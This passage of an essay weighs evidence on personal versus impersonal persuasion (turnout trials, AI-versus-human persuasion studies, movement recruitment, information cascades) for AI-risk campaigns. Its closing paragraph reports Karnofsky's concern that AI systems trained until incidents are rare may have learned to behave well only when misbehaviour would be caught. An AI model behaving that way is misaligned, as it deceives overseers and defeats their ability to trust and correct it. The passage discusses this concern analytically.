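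The effect was 5.1 points among people who lived with the volunteer. Stearns and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger relationships matter more, as one would expect if trust caused the effect. It may also be easier to get someone to vote if you live with them, since you can remind them and go together. The result could also be chance, because they looked at several subgroups. If the programme had no effect on anyone, five such comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong (p = 0.03) about one time in seven.

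Where the volunteers live may matter too. Handan-Nader, Ho and colleagues studied volunteers who canvassed neighbours in local elections, and found a 2.3% increase in turnout when volunteers worked close to home, as originally planned. Those who signed up outside their home districts had no significant effect. The difference may reflect voters' familiarity with the messenger, but the volunteers chose where to work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Most of the effect came from the first pair of voters on each volunteer's list, which suggests that many volunteers did little after that.

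The weakest result came from an experiment with pledges. Before the November 2022 elections, canvassers in four states got passers-by to pledge to remind up to five friends to vote. Some later got text messages reminding them of the pledge, and the others got nothing. Vote Rev's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024), which covers 67,880 friends, found that the reminders made no significant difference to whether the friends voted. The academic version, *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024), concludes that sending them is "not an effective use of resources".

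This trial tested reminders to the people who had pledged, and nobody knows how many of them contacted a friend, so it doesn't show that a friend's message is useless. But it is a bad sign for campaigns that end a video by asking viewers to tell five friends about AI risk, because those viewers have made even less of a commitment than someone who gave a canvasser five names.

Zucker (2020), in *The impact of a relational contact*, used 15 earlier studies to estimate how much a friend's message raises turnout among people who receive it. His preferred estimate is 2.8 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Zucker was Vote Rev's director of research, so he had an interest in the answer. A bigger problem is that most of the studies had no reliable record of who had contacted whom, so he had to assume a contact rate and divide by it. For one Texas study, the estimated effect was 2.8, 10 or 40 points,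 depending on the assumed rate. In the only sizeable study with a high and well-measured contact rate, from Wisconsin in 2016, the estimated effect was 2.0 points. Most people in that study were already very likely to vote, which left little room for turnout to rise.

Zucker thought 2.8 points was a cautious estimate of how much a friend raises turnout. Canvassers who are strangers raise it by about five or six points among the people they talk to, and he found it implausible that a friend would do worse. But the trials are supposed to test whether friends do better than strangers. If his numbers are taken literally, a stranger at the door is about twice as effective as a friend, per person reached. This is probably because many of the friends sent texts or emails, while the canvassers talked to people face to face. If so, how a message is delivered may matter more than who sends it.

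| Trial | People | Average rise across everyone assigned | Rise among those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout Nation captains, 2019 | 773 | 13.2 points | not measured |
| Outvote texts, 2018 | up to 195,118 | roughly 1.3 points (implied) | 8.3 points |
| Wisconsin volunteers, 2016 | 2,941, plus a control group | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Michigan restaurant workers, 2018 | 11,647 | 1.2 points | not measured |
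| Georgia texts on the spot, 2022 | 33,484 | 0.5 points | about 0.55 points |

By far the largest effect across everyone assigned comes from the smallest trial. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance, and the ones with exciting results get more attention. But the captains also had fewer people to contact than many other volunteers, and the Ohio organiser made it hard for them to do nothing unnoticed. Supervising 3,000 volunteers that closely is difficult.

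A replication of the captains trial would help a lot. Turnout Nation's *Research Reports* lists later trials in Atlanta in 2021 and in Texas in 2022, where most of the captains received a payment, but gives no effect sizes for either. There seems to have been no large trial of friends as messengers in the elections since 2022. Until there is one, it seems sensible to expect a typical large programme to produce one or two extra voters per hundred people, though a small, closely managed one might produce 13.

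### Fifty-one votes

The captains had a large effect per person but added few votes in total. They were assigned 387 people and raised turnout among them by 13.2 points, which is about 51 extra votes, or 1.2 per captain. If a mass text raises turnout by half a point, which Green and McClellan treat as a ceiling, a campaign would have to text about 10,200 strangers to get the same 51 votes. Because the captains' effect is uncertain, the number of strangers could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 15,000.

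If each text costs five cents (an invented price), 10,200 texts cost $510, or about $12 for each captain they would replace. Nobody recorded how long the captains worked, but several conversations with each of nine people would surely take a few hours, and the organisers put in time as well. At that price, the campaign gets votes more cheaply from texts than from captains, unless it counts the captains' time as nearly free.

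If the true effect of a mass text is 0.1 points, the campaign needs 51,000 texts, at about $59 per captain, and the two approaches are much closer. So although the captains' effect per person is at least 26 times that of a text, it isn't clear which approach wins more votes for the same effort.

The Michigan programme produced about 1.4 extra votes per $1,000, if its effect was real. Earlier programmes that worked through friends had averaged about four. Stearns and colleagues accept that less intensive methods such as mail were more cost-efficient, but note that their calculation leaves out lasting benefits, such as training volunteers for the next campaign. In Georgia, paid canvassers worked about 4,200 hours. If every friend in the trial had received a text, the measured effect would have produced about 170 votes, or one for every 25 hours of canvassing.

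Campaigns that rely on friends therefore use staff time as well as volunteers' time, because someone has to recruit the volunteers, teach them and check on them. The invented example of ten friends at the beginning left out this staff time. A person who only wants to talk to their own friends doesn't need an organiser, but then nobody makes sure that they do it.

### Whether a reminder resembles a warning

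Someone who reminds a friend to vote doesn't have to explain elections or why voting matters, because the friend has probably believed for years that they ought to vote and just hasn't got round to it. The election has a fixed date, everyone knows how to vote, and it is obvious afterwards whether they voted. Green and McClellan suspect that the captains did well partly because many people who think of themselves as voters skip local elections.

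Warning a friend that AI could kill everyone differs in several ways from urging them to vote. The friend may never have taken the idea seriously, so the speaker has to do the persuading that school, parents and the news have already done for voting. There is also no set date for acting, as there is with an election, and it is unclear what an ordinary person should do.

Writing to a legislator also starts from a lower rate than voting. The captains raised turnout from 32% to about 45%, which multiplies the odds of voting by about 1.75. If 1% of people would write to their legislator about AI without any contact, and a conversation with a friend multiplied those odds by the same amount, the share would rise to about 1.7%, a gain of roughly 0.7 points instead of 13. The campaign would then need about 135 of these conversations for one extra letter. The effect on the odds may not carry over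 from one action to another, but a full 13-point gain is less plausible for an action that hardly anyone takes.

On the other hand, people who already worry about AI but haven't acted resemble the occasional voter, and they may not need persuading. If Parliament is about to debate a bill to ban superintelligence, a friend can act much as the captains did by asking them to write to their MP by Thursday, helping with the first sentence, and checking on Friday whether they sent it.

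The voting trials are therefore better evidence for asking friends who are already worried to take a specific action than for trying to worry friends who aren't. An AI campaign might give volunteers a deadline and a short list of people to contact, and leave explaining the risk of extinction to books and long interviews.

### Strangers who change minds

Changing what people believe seems harder than getting them to act on a belief they already hold. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people long before election day, but the effects faded. Yet the same sort of canvassing can raise turnout by several percentage points among people who answer the door.

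That discouraging result may not apply to warning strangers about AI, because voters in a general election usually know which party they prefer and have heard most of the arguments. AI risk is newer, and opinions about it depend less on party loyalty, so they may be easier to change.

Broockman and Kalla had also shown that strangers can change minds. In Miami, canvassers went door to door and talked with people for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. They asked each person to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and listened to the answer. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. The first group became more accepting of transgender people, and the change lasted at least three months. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers were effective.

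None of the canvassers knew the people they talked to, so they didn't need a prior tie to change attitudes. They had ten minutes of someone's attention and a method that involved listening. Hobbhahn's conversations with academics, including people he met at a poster, had some of the same features. But the Miami study measured attitudes, and adopting a kinder view of a group is easier than accepting that everyone might die and doing something about it.

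### Doctors and peers

Health campaigns often ask people to do something harder than give an opinion. In 2021 Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told a random half of a large sample of Czech adults that about 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Most people had guessed a much lower figure. Vaccination was later about four percentage points higher among those told the correct figure, and the difference lasted for months.

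A survey result was enough even though the participants didn't know these doctors personally, which supports the ControlAI approach of handing over a list of scientists who have signed a warning. The comparison is imperfect because the Czech researchers could report near-agreement among doctors, while experts on AI disagree far more about the chance of extinction. If a campaigner quotes only the worried experts, anyone can challenge them by quoting the others.

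In Oakland, California, Marcella Alsan and colleagues offered free health checks to Black men and randomly assigned each man to a Black or non-Black doctor. When the men first chose which tests they wanted, after seeing only a photograph of the doctor, the doctor's race made little difference. After talking with the doctor, those who had met a Black doctor agreed to more tests, especially ones involving a needle.

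The men and the doctors were strangers, so the trial tested shared background rather than friendship. It gives some support to Geoffrey Miller's idea of addressing conservatives as a conservative. But the benefit appeared only after a conversation, which suggests that a campaign can't get it just by showing someone from the audience's background in an advertisement.

The evidence on peers as messengers is less encouraging. A large HIV prevention trial in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe identified popular people in each community and trained them to talk with their friends about safer sex. Risky behaviour fell in those communities, but it fell about as much in comparison communities that had testing and education without the trained peers. Without the comparison communities, the organisers would probably have concluded that the trained peers had caused the drop. The reports from people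 who talked to their colleagues about AI have no such comparison.

### When the messenger is a machine

If friends persuade people mainly because they have time to talk and can answer objections, an AI that talks faster and knows more could do as well or better without any relationship. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, all of whom were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade.

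In the experiment that measured an action, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had represented for years. They chatted by text with people who had just earned a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Other participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, or had a conversation on a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised about 6.6 pence more per person, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

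The AI raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers did. Part of the gap came from more people giving, since the share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and much of the rest came from larger gifts. For a campaign that needs signatures or letters, the 6-point difference matters more than the difference in money.

In other experiments, the AI systems also changed people's views on British political issues more than champion debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this mostly to the amount of information the AI provided. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no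 better than those who relied on facts.

This is a problem for the view that persuasion depends mainly on a relationship. Once the listener has agreed to talk, a friend who knows little about AI may be less convincing than a well-informed stranger or a chatbot. But the participants had signed up for a paid study and spent ten minutes or more in conversation, so the researchers already had their attention. Knowing someone plausibly helps most with getting that attention, which was an assumption behind the captains' trial. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. And canvassers usually work face to face, where nobody can deliver 300 words in under a second.

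The effects of both the AI and the human persuaders faded. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers. In the political experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

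If the effect of one conversation about AI risk fades as quickly, a friend's biggest advantage might be that they can bring it up again next month. A campaign can repeat an advertisement, but it can't easily ask each viewer what they have done since the last one. None of these experiments tested repeated conversations, so this is a guess.

Facts may also work better on opinions than on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by some of the same researchers, found that the conversations that changed opinions most weren't necessarily the ones that got people to sign or donate. So for the fundraising experiment, they had the AI explain what a small donation would achieve. Someone who wants a friend to write to a legislator might do better to explain what letters achieve than to list more reasons AI is dangerous.

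### Letters from an imaginary child

A campaign without access to people's real relatives could try to imitate them. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with climate change, which resembles AI risk in that much of the harm lies in the future. American parents each read one of three texts about life in 2050: a factual report, a letter from an invented stranger, or a letter that an AI had written in the voice of their own child as an adult, using the child's name, age and location. Each text described one future with strong climate policies and one without.

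Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations than the report did. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. Parents who read the letters also came to see the good future as less likely, which may have made action seem less worthwhile.

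The results don't rule out a modest effect on giving. Donations were 4 percentage points more common after the child's letter than after the report, with an interval from −2 to 10 points. The analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who had read about both futures. That left 659 in the report group and 480 in the child's-letter group, so if the groups began at about the same size, more people stopped reading the letters than the report. Those who kept reading may have been unusually patient or interested in the climate, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

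The parents knew that their child hadn't written the letter, so it appealed to their feelings for their child but not to their trust in the child. Nobody at home would ask what they had decided, either. A real child might have more influence. Powdthavee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Helena Fornwagner and Oliver Hauser in which parents spent substantially more on climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. Of all these experiments, it comes closest to comparing someone familiar with a stranger in the same role while measuring a real action, but the child only watched and didn't have to persuade the parent of anything.

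## How people come to join a cause, and whether they bring others

Voting, or giving away part of a £1 bonus, takes a few minutes. Campaigners on AI risk also need people who will volunteer for years or change career, and researchers can't randomly assign anyone to do that. Sociologists have instead tried to work out what brought people into earlier movements by studying those who joined.

### What studies of movements can show

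In almost every movement that Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson studied in *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), most members had joined through a friend, relative or acquaintance. The researchers used published accounts of how members had joined various movements, their own research on two religious groups in the United States, and answers from university students. Earlier researchers had mostly explained joining by people's motives and state of mind.

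The clear exception was Hare Krishna, whose members mostly recruited strangers in public places. The movement expected members to give up outside ties, so they had few friends left to ask. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, described another exception, arguing that New Age groups and similar "marketed" movements attract people who lack close social networks, and that these movements then lack the support of grassroots groups. A movement can evidently build a following among strangers, though perhaps a less organised one.

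These accounts start with people who joined, which makes it hard to say what caused them to join. Suppose 80% of a movement's members were invited by someone they knew. If 80% of all invitations also came from acquaintances, those invitations worked no better than invitations from strangers. People mostly talk to people they know, so we would expect most recruits to come through acquaintances even if knowing the inviter made no difference.

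The 1964 Freedom Summer campaign brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and three campaigners were murdered as it began. In a 1986 study, the sociologist Doug McAdam used the original application forms to compare accepted applicants who went with those who withdrew. Both groups had supported the cause strongly enough to apply, but those who went had more ties to other participants, belonged to more organisations and had done more civil rights work before.

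Since everyone in McAdam's study had applied, differences in belief can't easily explain who went. But friendships weren't randomly assigned. Applicants with several activist friends may also have had more experience, more supportive parents or more money for the summer, and any of these could explain why they went. The study also covers only the last step, from a written commitment to going, so it is of little use to someone trying to get a sceptical colleague interested in AI risk. It is more relevant to people who already worry and have half decided to do something.

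Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) interviewed residents of a Dutch town before and after a large demonstration in The Hague in 1983 against the deployment of cruise missiles. To take part, a resident had to agree with the aim, hear about the demonstration, decide to go and then overcome any obstacles, such as illness or a lack of transport. Most residents agreed with the aim and many had heard about the demonstration, but few decided to go, and many of them stayed at home.

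The best way to raise attendance at a march depends on where people drop out. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 700 agree with a march, 500 of them hear about it, 80 decide to go and 40 turn up. If a campaign persuaded the other 300 people and they behaved like the first 700, attendance would rise from 40 to 57. If friends doubled the share of informed sympathisers who decide to go, it would rise to 80. The estimate of 57 is generous, because newly persuaded people are probably less keen than the rest. American opinion on AI looks similar, in that many people are worried but very few treat the worry as a priority.

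The Dutch interviews show where people dropped out, but only partly explain why. Those who decided to go may have had more friends going or cared more to begin with.

Some people who sign up for AI protests don't come, too. A commenter on the annual review by PauseAI UK pointed out that more than 100 people signed up for a protest in June 2025 and about 75 came. For the London march of February 2026, 227 people signed up through PauseAI's page. About 300 marched, but roughly half of them came through Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms that had its own sign-up page. PauseAI therefore brought about 150 people, two-thirds of the number who had signed up. These losses are modest compared with those in the Dutch town, because people who have filled in a form have already mostly decided to go.

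PauseAI UK finds it much easier to get people to sign up for a conference or talk than for a protest, so it holds a protest around the same time and invites the attendees. This approach fits McAdam's finding about prior experience, though people who attend a talk and then a protest may have been willing to protest all along.

### How people entered the circles around AI safety

Many of the people now working on AI safety came to it through effective altruism, which has surveyed its own members for years. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, report where over 3,500 respondents first heard of the movement and what was important in getting them involved. Respondents could choose only one answer to the first question but several to the second. The 2024 edition repeated both questions with roughly 1,850 respondents, a figure given by Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community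 members prioritize?*

| Route | First heard, 2022 | First heard, 2024 | Important for getting involved, 2022 | Important for getting involved, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 22.6% | 17.9% | 44.0% | 45% |
| 80,000 Hours (a careers advice nonprofit) | 13.5% | 15.8% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Book, article or blog post | 13.1% | 12.7% | several separate answers | several separate answers |
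| Local or university group | not among the top three | about 8% | 36.8% | 30.6% |

Personal contact was the most common answer to the first question both times, but most people first heard of the movement in some other way. On the second question, more people chose 80,000 Hours, which anyone can find online, than personal contact. Many had found its website by searching for something like "ethical careers". Relatively few mentioned its advertisements, though some may have clicked a paid link in their search results.

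The routes also bring in different people. In 2022, 30.2% of women and non-binary respondents had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact, compared with 18.4% of men. Men were somewhat more likely to have come through podcasts, blogs and LessWrong. A movement that relied entirely on long articles might therefore end up with an even higher proportion of men.

Personal ties seem to matter more for deeper involvement. In the 2024 edition, 60.9% of highly engaged respondents said that contact with other members had been important, compared with 26.5% of other respondents. The gap was much smaller for 80,000 Hours (62.1% and 55.8%). This resembles McAdam's result, but the causation could run the other way, because people who become heavily involved meet more members and so are more likely to meet one who matters to them.

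In 2020, the funder Open Phil, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed a narrower group made up of people doing, or likely to do, work meant to protect humanity's long-term future, much of it on AI. An analyst read 217 accounts of how they first encountered these ideas and found that another person was involved in 36% of them. The figure fell by about 10 points when she counted only cases where that other person was central to the story. If a friend recommended a book to someone in passing, and that person found the book persuasive, she credited the book. She admitted that the distinction was hard to make.

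No single person had introduced more than two of these respondents. The accounts suggest that many people each brought in one or two others, at least in this sample. If so, a newcomer to the cause has less reason to leave recruiting to a few gifted people.

Coefficient Giving repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), written by a member of its staff, gives the results. Respondents listed the four biggest influences on their careers without seeing a list of options. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%, effective altruism conferences at 12% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing at 11%. Only 2% listed MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, and 2% listed an online course on AI safety.

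Those last two figures are weak evidence about such programmes today, because the answers mostly describe careers that changed between 2020 and 2022, when fewer people had taken part in the programmes. Coefficient Giving also found some of its respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field, many of which it funds. This may have affected both who answered and what they mentioned. Its staff member thinks that newcomers now more often meet AI safety without going through effective altruism first. Comparable entry figures for the courses, fellowships and campaign groups of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to be public.

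University groups are hard to place on either side of the debate, because a student who walks up to a stall at the start of term is usually talking to strangers, and friendships form later. Adam Kaufman, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group on AI safety and then made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he became convinced that the problem was urgent. He thinks he probably wouldn't have considered working on it himself without being around people who planned to.

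Max Nadeau, who now funds technical research at Coefficient Giving, had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming and that someone should make sure it went well. He didn't know anyone was working on it until he met the people at Harvard who were. He needed a group to join and work to do, and another argument about the danger would not have helped.

Marius Hobbhahn, whose conversations with academics were described earlier, followed a mixed route. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. People he admired then nudged him towards safety work, a grant removed his worry about money, and MATS gave him time to develop the plan for Apollo Research, the organisation he now runs. These stories show that a single answer to "where did you first hear about this?" captures little of how someone joined. They can't show how common such routes are, because the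 Coefficient Giving staff member chose them partly to make a case for recruitment work, and says so.

### Why the shares are not conversion rates

In the 2022 survey, 22.6% of respondents came through personal contacts and 13.1% through reading. These figures don't show whether friends are more effective than articles, because the survey was for members and so left out people who heard the message and did nothing.

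Suppose 23 people joined after hearing from friends and 13 after reading an article. All the exposure figures here are invented.

| Invented case | Joined | Heard or read the message | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: friends | 23 | 500 | 4.6% |
| A: article | 13 | 50,000 | 0.026% |
| B: friends | 23 | 20,000 | 0.115% |
| B: article | 13 | 2,000 | 0.65% |

The survey of members would give the same results in case A, where friends convert people at almost 180 times the article's rate, as in case B, where the article converts people at more than five times the rate friends do. Case B is less far-fetched than it may look, since it only requires 2,000 members who each mention the cause to ten people, and an article in a specialist magazine.

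Even with the correct rate, a campaigner wouldn't know what to do. If each of the 500 conversations in case A took an hour, the friends spent about 22 hours per recruit. If the article took 40 hours to write and publish, it took about three hours per recruit, despite its tiny conversion rate. Some recruits in both groups would have joined anyway.

Surveys of the general public could supply part of the missing information. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults on whether they had heard of effective altruism and various people and organisations connected with it. Researchers can use such a survey to estimate roughly how many people have heard of the idea. To estimate what share of people join after a friend tells them about it, they would also have to ask people who never joined whether a friend had told them, and many would have forgotten.

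The survey's respondents are also a selected group, because most people who lost interest have left. If people who came through articles leave sooner than those who came through friends, the survey will overstate the importance of friends in bringing people in. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* notes that the main survey covers active members and that data on people at earlier stages are scarce. But its own sample, 63 British teenagers who had already joined one programme, is too small and selective to fill the gap.

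How the survey reaches people also affects the result. 80,000 Hours sends its own audience a link to the questionnaire. When the researchers left out respondents who came through that link in 2024, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%.

One comparison partly makes up for the missing exposure figures. In a discussion of the 2022 results, one of the researchers pointed out that more members had read a book about effective altruism than had attended a local group, yet considerably more said groups were important to their involvement than said the same of books. Among members, groups therefore seem to matter to a larger share of the people exposed to them. The comparison leaves out people who went to one meeting or read one book and didn't get involved.

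Many people also need more than one route. Suppose that 10 of the 23 people who joined through friends did so only because the friend sent them the article. Without the article, the movement would lose those 10 and the 13 who found it on their own. Without the friends, it would lose all 23 who joined through them. Each route is therefore responsible for 23 of the 36 recruits, and the two figures add up to 46 because 10 people are counted twice. A survey that allows only one answer can't show this overlap. In the 2024 responses, people often said that a friend had sent them to 80,000 Hours, and a campaign that cut either the friends or the website would lose them.

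A friend's influence is similarly hard to measure. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that someone who gets an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk has almost doubled their own lifetime impact. That assumes the friend would otherwise never have done it. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. The argument counts the friend's whole career, and six months is one eightieth of a 40-year career. Others, such as Kaufman, describe much larger effects, but nobody can observe what they would have done without their friends.

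### Whether the first circle passes the message on

Starting with people who trust you reaches few people unless they tell others, so the message's spread depends on how many new recruits each recruit brings in. Suppose everyone who joins talks to ten new friends. If 2% of those friends join, each recruit brings in 0.2 more on average, and ten initial recruits eventually become 12.5. At 5%, the ten become 20. At 10%, each recruit brings in one more on average, and the movement keeps growing until recruits run out of new friends to ask.

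The formula is *total recruits = initial recruits ÷ (1 − recruits brought in by each recruit)*, as long as each recruit brings in fewer than one. A small difference in a friend's conversion rate therefore changes the total much more when each recruit brings in almost one other person than when each brings in far fewer. The number each recruit brings in should fall over time, because friends of friends often know each other and the keenest people tend to join early.

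Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld gave the classic account of how messages travel beyond their first audience. In the 1940s, researchers interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, to learn whose advice they followed on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and then tried to interview some of the people they named. In Katz and Lazarsfeld's "two-step flow", newspapers and radio reach certain attentive people, who pass the ideas on to those around them. On this account, a public campaign and a conversation between friends are two stages of the same process.

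The women usually turned to different people for different subjects, so someone whose advice they took on films might have no influence on them in politics. The study also relied on people's memories of who had influenced them, so it describes how advice seemed to pass from person to person but doesn't measure how much difference it made.

According to Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, most sociologists of protest now think mobilisation spreads mainly through personal networks, although organisations and the media also play a part. PauseAI has built its plans on this research. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, say that organisers should train the next organisers, so that growth doesn't depend on how many staff the group can hire. They cite Snow and colleagues, McAdam, and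 Damon Centola, a sociologist who studies how behaviour spreads.

Centola argues that news can spread through a single contact, but that people usually need encouragement from several before they do something demanding or unfamiliar. He tested this by building an online health community and giving each member a set of anonymous "health buddies". In some versions a member's buddies were also connected to each other, and in others the links were random. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies got a message about it. About 54% of members registered in the clustered networks, and about 38% in the random ones.

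If joining an AI campaign works the same way, it can help when campaigners' circles of friends overlap. Ten campaigners with ten conversations each can reach 100 people once, or 20 people five times. If everyone needs to hear from two people before acting, the first plan would recruit nobody, while the second might recruit up to 20.

In Centola's online experiment, people were more likely to register for a health forum when they heard from several buddies, even without any trust between them. The buddies were strangers who never learned each other's names, so the experiment doesn't show that demanding public commitments depend on trusted ties, as Da Rui and Fournes take his work to mean. Registering for a forum is also much easier than standing in the street with a sign about extinction.

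Economists have since tested how information spreads by "seeding" it, or giving it to a few people in a community, and measuring what everyone else does. In India, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues told a few people in each of several hundred villages about vaccination camps. Where they told people whom neighbours had named as good at spreading news, 22% more children were vaccinated each month than where they told randomly chosen people. Telling the good spreaders also worked better than telling people whom the villagers respected. This casts some doubt on the idea that trust is what makes a good messenger, and a campaign may spread a warning more effectively through talkative people than through admired ones.

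In a trial in rural Honduras, researchers gave vitamins and a water purifier to a few people in each village, along with vouchers to share. Starting with friends named by randomly chosen villagers, rather than with randomly chosen villagers themselves, got more people to use the vitamins but didn't clearly increase use of the water purifier. Starting with the best-connected villagers didn't clearly help with either product. Like the HIV trial described earlier, this trial gives reason not to assume that popular people will change what their friends do.

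Centola's theory found more support in Malawi, where Lori Beaman and colleagues trained a few farmers in each of 200 villages in a new planting technique. Most farmers had to learn about it from more than one person before they tried it. Choosing trainees whose contacts overlapped could therefore work better than letting the local agricultural officer choose them.

Another Indian experiment closely resembles the choice between warning a small circle and warning the whole public. In 2016 India's government suddenly withdrew most of the country's banknotes, and people were confused about the rules. Banerjee, Emily Breza and colleagues explained the rules either to every household in a village or to only a few. When everyone knew who had been told, telling a few people led to more conversations, better knowledge and better decisions than telling everyone. The researchers think people are embarrassed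 to ask about something they were supposed to have read, but are happy to question a neighbour known to have the answer.

AI risk also raises many questions that a leaflet can't answer, so a campaign might gain by publicizing which local people are happy to talk about it. But the villagers had an urgent reason to ask, because their savings were at stake. Someone who has never thought about AI risk has no such reason, and may first need to hear about it on the news.

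All of these seeding trials spread practical information or products. People could soon check whether a vaccine camp was open or a planting technique worked, but they can't check a warning about extinction that way. The spread of support for ControlAI's statement among parliamentarians might be a closer parallel, but no one has published how many signed because of a colleague.

PauseAI's growth doesn't show whether its members recruit their friends. It began on Discord, an online chat service, where its founder recruited members. In Germany, an experienced volunteer travels to each city where a local group is starting and helps with flyers and online advertising. These methods mostly reach strangers, although da Rui and Fournes stress recruitment through existing relationships. They also mention new volunteers who still felt awkward talking to their families about AI risk. If that is common,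 people may join a group partly to find others they can talk to about it, and only later bring in people they already knew.

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has roughly doubled every seven months. If members' friends were the only source of new people, each attendee would be bringing about one more every seven months. But the commenter who checked the sign-ups doubted that so few protests could establish a steady trend, especially as half the people at the largest march came from another group. PauseAI UK itself expects to grow mainly because of progress in AI, as worried people search online and find a group with a memorable name.

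## The risks of using personal trust to persuade

People tend to listen patiently when a friend warns them about AI risk. Their patience helps exaggerated arguments as well as sound ones, and the friend may not know which they are passing on. The evidence on these risks is more limited than the evidence on whether friends persuade. It consists of a few experiments on other subjects, a long argument about how the AI companies began, and complaints from people who felt recruited.

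### Agreement that nobody checked

Deferring to a friend who has studied a subject is often sensible, because nobody can check everything they believe. It becomes a problem when other people count that deference as extra evidence. If Ana spends a year studying AI risk and nine friends take her word for it, ten people hold her view but only she has examined the subject. A newcomer who meets all ten may think they have all looked into it.

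Economists call a more general version of this an information cascade. Suppose colleagues announce one after another whether they think a warning about AI is sound. Each has read the evidence alone and has a two in three chance of being right. The first says what she thinks, and the second goes with his own judgment even if it conflicts with hers. But if the first two agree, the third has good reason to join them even if her own reading points the other way, because two readings outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after her, so from the third person on, nobody's answer adds any information.

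In this example the group ends up agreeing on the wrong answer one time in five. The first two people are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9, and if they split, the next pair effectively starts again. Everyone in the cascade behaves reasonably, but the group uses almost none of what its members know. If 100 people instead wrote down their own judgement and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

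Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced such cascades in a laboratory in the 1990s. Students took turns guessing which of two urns balls were being drawn from. Before guessing, each student privately saw one ball and heard the earlier guesses. Many followed the earlier guesses against their own evidence, and sometimes the whole group was wrong.

Friends can also exchange reasons, which the students could not, so real conversations should do better. But a commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay attacking AI risk campaigners, thought that many people who expect very advanced AI soon are only repeating other people's arguments, because they couldn't discuss them in depth or say what would change their minds. The commenter had also asked more than five funders about research on enhancing human intelligence, and all of them dismissed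 it because AI would arrive too soon. Another participant replied that he had thought about the arguments and found them convincing. An outsider can't easily tell who has thought the arguments through and who is repeating them, and a funder who defers to others may turn down good projects as a result.

Lists of signatures can have the same weakness. García Martínez of ControlAI found that British politicians felt safer signing its statement once people they trusted had signed. This helps the campaign, but it means 125 signatures represent fewer than 125 independent judgements about extinction.

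A speaker can reduce the problem by asking for the listener's view before giving their own, and by saying which claims they have checked and which they took from someone else. Both steps make the speaker a little less persuasive.

### The friend who keeps half the message

Warning a friend about AI can also backfire if she accepts only part of the argument. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, described this risk on his blog, Cold Takes. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could become extremely powerful within your lifetimes, and that building it hastily could be disastrous. You start with how powerful AI could become, because she won't care about the danger until she believes that, and because it is easier to understand. She accepts it, but before you get to the danger, she concludes that people she approves of had better build powerful AI first, and she goes off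 to help them do it as fast as possible.

Karnofsky contrasts a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI, with a "caution" frame, in which a race could leave everyone worse off. People who hold the competition frame will often want to speed up work that people who hold the caution frame want to slow down. He says he has seen this happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples, so nobody else can check them. He worries most about national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

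Listeners may also learn that AI is dangerous without learning how. Suppose companies train their systems until alarming incidents become rare. Karnofsky fears that this training may have taught the systems to behave well only when people would catch them misbehaving. A listener who has heard only that AI might misbehave may decide that the problem is solved and support developing AI as fast as possible.

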